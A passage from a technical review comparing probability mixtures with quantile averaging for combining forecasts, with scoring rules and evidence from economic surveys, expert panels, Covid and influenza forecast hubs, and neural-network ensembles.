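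They fitted the method to the first half of the Covid data, updated it weekly and tested it on the second half. Across all 52 series, radial averaging improved on the equal mixture by 4.0% and angular averaging by 2.2%, while quantile averaging was 4.5% worse. For the US total, quantile averaging was still the best, with a 12.5% improvement compared with 11.1% for radial averaging. These figures are encouraging, but the comparison did not include the median or a trimmed mixture, both of which had done well in Taylor and Meng's test on the same forecasts.

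Radial averaging did badly in a few states because one forecaster submitted extreme outliers in two weeks. The first week caused most of the error because the fitted point was based only on earlier weeks, which had no similar outliers. Yu and colleagues suggest removing the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before averaging the rest, but this would also remove an outlying forecast that was right.

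## What tests on real forecasts show

Researchers have compared the mixture and the quantile average on economic surveys, expert panels, epidemics and neural networks. Their results conflict, partly because they measured success differently.

### Checking calibration and scoring forecasts

The most direct check of calibration is a histogram of the cumulative probabilities that the combined forecast gave to the outcomes, using ten equal bins between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, the bars have similar heights. Tall bars at both ends are a sign of overconfidence, and a hump in the middle is a sign of underconfidence. With 50 forecasts, each bar should contain about five outcomes, but chance alone often makes it three or seven, so small differences in height are weak evidence of miscalibration.

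Coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside, say, the 95% intervals, is a cruder version of this check. Both checks can miss errors that cancel out. If a forecast is too narrow while an epidemic grows and too wide in quiet months, its 95% intervals can still contain 95% of the year's outcomes. Neither check rewards sharpness. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of cases every month will pass both without indicating whether next month will be unusual.

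The CRPS takes sharpness into account too. Forecasting hubs collect quantiles instead of whole curves, so they use a close relative of it, the weighted interval score. In the version that Fakoor and colleagues give, an interval that should miss the outcome with probability α costs

α · (width of the interval) + 2 · (distance from the outcome to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. The score adds up these costs over all the intervals. If 110 cases occur, forecaster A's 90% interval, which is 33 cases wide, costs 3.3. Forecaster B's is half as wide, but it starts 1.8 cases above the outcome, so it costs 5.2.

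### A guarantee that both rules share

Under the CRPS, neither rule can do worse than the average of its members' scores. For the mixture, this follows from Krüger's result that its score is the members' average minus their disagreement. Taylor and Meng proved it for the quantile average, and the reason is clearest when the CRPS is written in terms of quantiles:

CRPS = 2 ∫ L(θ) dθ, taken over all levels from 0 to 1.

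If q is the forecast's θ-quantile and y is the outcome, the penalty L(θ) is θ(y − q) when the outcome is above q and (1 − θ)(q − y) when it is below. Plotted against q, the penalty is a V with its lowest point at the outcome. If the members' quantiles are on opposite sides of the outcome, averaging them cancels some of the error, so the penalty of the average quantile is lower than the members' average penalty. If they are all on the same side, the two penalties are equal.

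For A and B, the scores at four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Cases that occur | Members' average CRPS | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 110 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 140 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 25.8 |

The guarantee is no reason to prefer either rule. In the table, the mixture improves on the members' average score by 3.0 wherever the outcome falls. The quantile average improves on it by 4.9 when the outcome is midway between the two forecasters, but not at all when the outcome is far above both. If the members' forecasts differ, the mixture therefore has a better CRPS than the quantile average whenever the outcome lies far outside all of them.

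The guarantees differ slightly under other scores. Taylor and Meng report that the mixture and the quantile average both have a guarantee under the logarithmic score. Under the quadratic score, which is based on squared densities, the mixture still has a guarantee, but the quantile average has one only under extra conditions.

### Why ordinary scores miss rare outcomes

Suppose A adds a warning to the usual forecast by giving a 1% chance to exactly 300 cases and keeping the usual forecast for the other 99%. In ordinary months the warning raises A's average CRPS from 5.64 to 5.66. If 300 cases do occur, it lowers A's CRPS from 194 to 190. The CRPS squares probabilities, so it barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave a disaster a 1% chance from one who gave it none. The logarithmic score changes much more because it depends directly on the probability given to what happened. The warning has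 no effect on the scores the hubs use if it lies beyond the 99% quantile, the highest one the hubs collect.

An analyst can check the tail directly by counting how often outcomes exceed the 99% quantile, but this takes a long record. In 100 independent forecasts, the chance of seeing no such outcome is 37% if the tail is correct and 13% if these outcomes are twice as likely as forecast. The analyst needs about 850 independent forecasts, or 16 years of weekly ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size at the 5% significance level. About 100 are enough if the outcomes happen 5% of the time instead of 1%.

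Forecasts for 50 states in the same week provide much less evidence than 50 independent forecasts would, because they share the same epidemic wave and the same models' mistakes.

Finance is one field with records long enough for these tests. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) compared ways to combine 90 methods of forecasting value at risk, the loss that an investment should exceed only with a small fixed probability. It used 1,800 days of data to fit the methods and combining rules. Averaging probabilities was among the best rules, and it gave more extreme forecasts than a simple average of the methods' values. A trimmed average that gave more extreme forecasts also did well, which suggests that the simple average understated the risk.

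### Economic surveys

Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the mixture with the quantile average on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the mixture was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The second result is surprising because an overconfident mixture is already too narrow and the quantile average is narrower still, but it fits their argument that the quantile average can have a better shape.

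Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison with data through 2023 and added the European Central Bank's survey. Each quarter, the respondents forecast the figure for the current calendar year. The scores below are in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Quarters tested | Mixture, CRPS | Quantile average, CRPS | Improvement from averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 156 | 0.380 | 0.381 | −0.2% |
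| US inflation | 208 | 0.364 | 0.359 | 1.4% |
| Euro area growth | 88 | 0.804 | 0.814 | −1.3% |
| Euro area inflation | 88 | 0.669 | 0.679 | −1.6% |
| Euro area unemployment | 88 | 0.226 | 0.232 | −2.9% |

The quantile average kept its lead only for US inflation. All the differences are small, and so are the samples. The four forecasts made during a year share one outcome, so 88 quarters contain only 22 outcomes. Someone combining forecasts from a survey like these has little reason to expect the two rules to differ much in CRPS.

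The longer period includes the 2020 recession and the inflation that followed. Narrow forecasts tend to score worse when such surprises occur, which might explain why the quantile average's lead shrank, but this is a guess. Taylor and Meng also found that the quantile average did particularly well in the tails of these forecasts, which is evidence that it doesn't always make tails too thin.

Results from other fields also don't consistently favour either rule. Of three electricity-price studies that Taylor and Meng cite, two favoured the mixture and one favoured the quantile average. In a study of wave heights, the two rules were about equally accurate.

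### Cooke's expert panels

The strongest evidence against quantile averaging comes from Cooke, who compared three rules on 49 studies carried out since 2006. In these studies, 530 experts gave percentiles for 580 test questions from their own fields. Cooke scored each combined forecast as the classical model scores an individual expert. The test rejects a forecast at the 5% level if its accuracy score is below 0.05.

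| | Performance-weighted mixture | Equal mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies where the test rejects it at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Studies where the test rejects it at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average informativeness | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Average of accuracy × informativeness | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Studies where it has the highest product | 40 | 5 | 4 |

The quantile average was about twice as informative as the equal mixture, but it failed the accuracy test in more than half the studies. The difference is far too large to be luck. The performance-weighted mixture had an advantage in the last two rows because Cooke set its weights using the same questions it was tested on.

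The tests rarely rejected the equal mixture, but with so few questions they rarely detect forecasts that are too wide. Suppose a mixture's 90% intervals are so wide that they contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the median. The mixture would pass easily, with an accuracy score of 0.55. The test would need nearly 40 questions with the same pattern to reject it, and none of the 49 studies had more than 21. The results show that quantile averages often failed, but not that the mixtures had the right width.

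The product of the two scores does penalise excess width, and on average it was almost the same for the equal mixture and the quantile average. But the quantile average performed erratically. In Cooke's figures, its product was higher than the equal mixture's in about 15 studies, sometimes by a wide margin, and practically zero in others.

The intervals were too narrow, and the centres were often wrong as well. Cooke cites an earlier comparison of combined medians with the true values. The geometric mean of the errors was 43% of the true value for the equal mixture and 63% for an average of the experts' medians. The ordinary mean was 3.8 times the true value for the mixture and 1,472 times for the averaged medians. A single expert who is wrong by several orders of magnitude can pull the average that far off, but has little effect on the mixture's median. Averaging the logarithms of the medians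 instead would probably have prevented the worst errors.

Nobody could have predicted the quantile average's failures from the forecasts alone. In two panels, IQearn and puig-oil, some of the experts' 90% intervals did not overlap, the experts were about equally informative, and the equal mixture passed easily. But the quantile average scored 0.45 in the first panel and about 0.0000000002 in the second. According to Cooke, the main difference was where the true values fell relative to the experts' answers. Across all the studies, the quantile average's accuracy was only weakly correlated with the number of experts, the number of questions and the informativeness of the most confident expert.

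### Forecasting Covid deaths

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It first averaged the forecasts' quantiles, switched early on to their median, and adopted a weighted combination of quantiles in November 2021. Shandross and colleagues explain that the median did about as well as a weighted average and was less sensitive to changes in individual models' performance.

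*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) examined 79 weeks of the Hub's death forecasts, made one to four weeks ahead. Across the 50 states, the Hub's combined forecast had 95% intervals that contained 90% of the outcomes and 50% intervals that contained 53%. Most of the individual models were overconfident. Of the 26 compared with the combined forecast, not counting the Hub's own baseline, half had 95% intervals that contained less than 78% of the outcomes, and the worst model's contained only 31%.

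Combining overconfident models by quantiles can therefore give nearly the right coverage, probably because the models' errors partly cancel. The combined forecast had the most accurate centre, so intervals of ordinary width around it contained more of the outcomes. It also had the best weighted interval score, 39% better than the baseline, which projected the latest week's deaths forward.

Its calibration was worse in some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, where its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. The forecasts were generally too low when deaths were rising and too high when deaths were falling. Combining models does not cancel their errors when they all miss a turning point in the same direction.

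Cramer and colleagues did not compare the Hub's forecast with a mixture. In Taylor and Meng's test on the Hub's data, the quantile average beat the mixture for the national total but lost to it overall. It trailed the mixture most, by 8.6%, in the 17 states with the most deaths.

Outlying teams seem to account for much of the quantile average's deficit against the mixture. When Taylor and Meng removed the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before averaging quantiles, the overall deficit shrank from 5.0% to 1.2%. The median, which outliers hardly affect, did slightly better than the mixture. But in the 17 states with the most deaths, the trimmed quantile average still did 4.8% worse than the mixture.

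Teams in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected the epidemic months ahead under stated assumptions, such as how many people would accept a vaccine, sometimes with only four models. Shandross and colleagues report that a trimmed mixture performed best there, because the models were more overconfident than in short-term forecasting.

### Two influenza seasons

Shandross and colleagues also compared the rules on forecasts from FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting programme. The data covered 42 models from 25 teams over 53 weekly rounds in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The teams predicted hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. The table gives averages over the states and territories.

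| | Weighted interval score | Average error of the median | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of the quantiles | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile average | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| FluSight's baseline model | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The mixture had the best overall score and nearly perfect 95% intervals, although its 50% intervals were somewhat too wide. The quantile average was the worst of the three combinations on every measure except the coverage of 50% intervals. To compute the mixture, Shandross and colleagues had to fill in the tails beyond the reported quantiles, but the choice between normal and lognormal tails barely affected its scores.

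The mixture did especially well in the second season, which had an unusually early and large peak that many models missed. In the milder season, the two quantile rules were more reliable. Earlier research on short-term forecasts had generally found the mixture's intervals too wide, so Shandross and colleagues warn that its success may not carry over to ordinary seasons.

An earlier preprint of this study by Shandross and colleagues ranked the median first and the mixture second, so the order seems to depend on details of the data or the analysis. The quantile average came last in both versions. FluSight still uses the unweighted median. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) cites the median's robust performance in past influenza forecasting.

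### Ensembles of neural networks

When copies of a neural network differ only in their random starting points, their disagreement is close to pure noise, so theory favours averaging their quantiles. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* tested this with simulations and with forecasts of wind gusts, using three types of network. It compared a mixture with quantile averages of the form

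combined quantile = a + w · (sum of the networks' quantiles).

With n networks, setting a = 0 and w = 1/n gives the ordinary quantile average. The researchers also fitted a, w or both by minimising the CRPS on data not used for training. Changing a shifts the forecast, while raising w above 1/n widens it but usually moves its centre too.

The quantile method performed better than the mixture, as the theory predicts. Part of its advantage may come from the fitted versions, which correct bias and spread, unlike the mixture. However, the paper also cites two other studies of neural networks in which mixing made the forecasts underconfident.

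### Why the results conflict

The choice of score explains some of the conflict. In the influenza data, the mixture did better on the weighted interval score and 95% coverage, but the median of the quantiles did better on 50% coverage and the error of its central forecast. Cooke's accuracy test counts how many true values fall outside an interval, not how far outside they fall, and with about ten questions it seldom detects intervals that are too wide. Scoring Cooke's panels by CRPS would show how much of the disagreement with the economic surveys comes from the test.

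The most common explanation for the mixture's successes is that its members are overconfident. In theory, the mixture's extra width hurts when its members are calibrated and can help when they are too narrow. The expert panels fit this explanation well, since only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts, or 26%, passed the accuracy test at the 5% level. The neural networks and the Scenario Modeling Hub fit it too. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the quantile average won on US surveys when the mixture was already overconfident, and it won for national Covid deaths even though most of the Hub's models were overconfident at the state level. A direct test would correct each member's width and then compare the rules again.

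The distance between forecasters also matters, because averaging the quantiles of forecasters who are far apart relies on the truth lying somewhere between them. This effect is harder to isolate in real data. In the simulated epidemic, a mixture did much better when models differed on a structural assumption, and the trimming results for Covid deaths suggest that distant outliers hurt the quantile average. But the IQearn and puig-oil panels both contained experts who were far apart, and the quantile average failed badly in only one of them.

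When an outcome falls far outside every member's forecast, the mixture necessarily has a better CRPS than the quantile average. The two influenza seasons follow this pattern, but two seasons are too few to measure how large the effect usually is. Because such surprises favour the mixture, a short, uneventful record can make the quantile average look better than it would over a longer period. An analyst who picks a rule from a short record should check whether it includes an outcome that surprised most of the forecasters.
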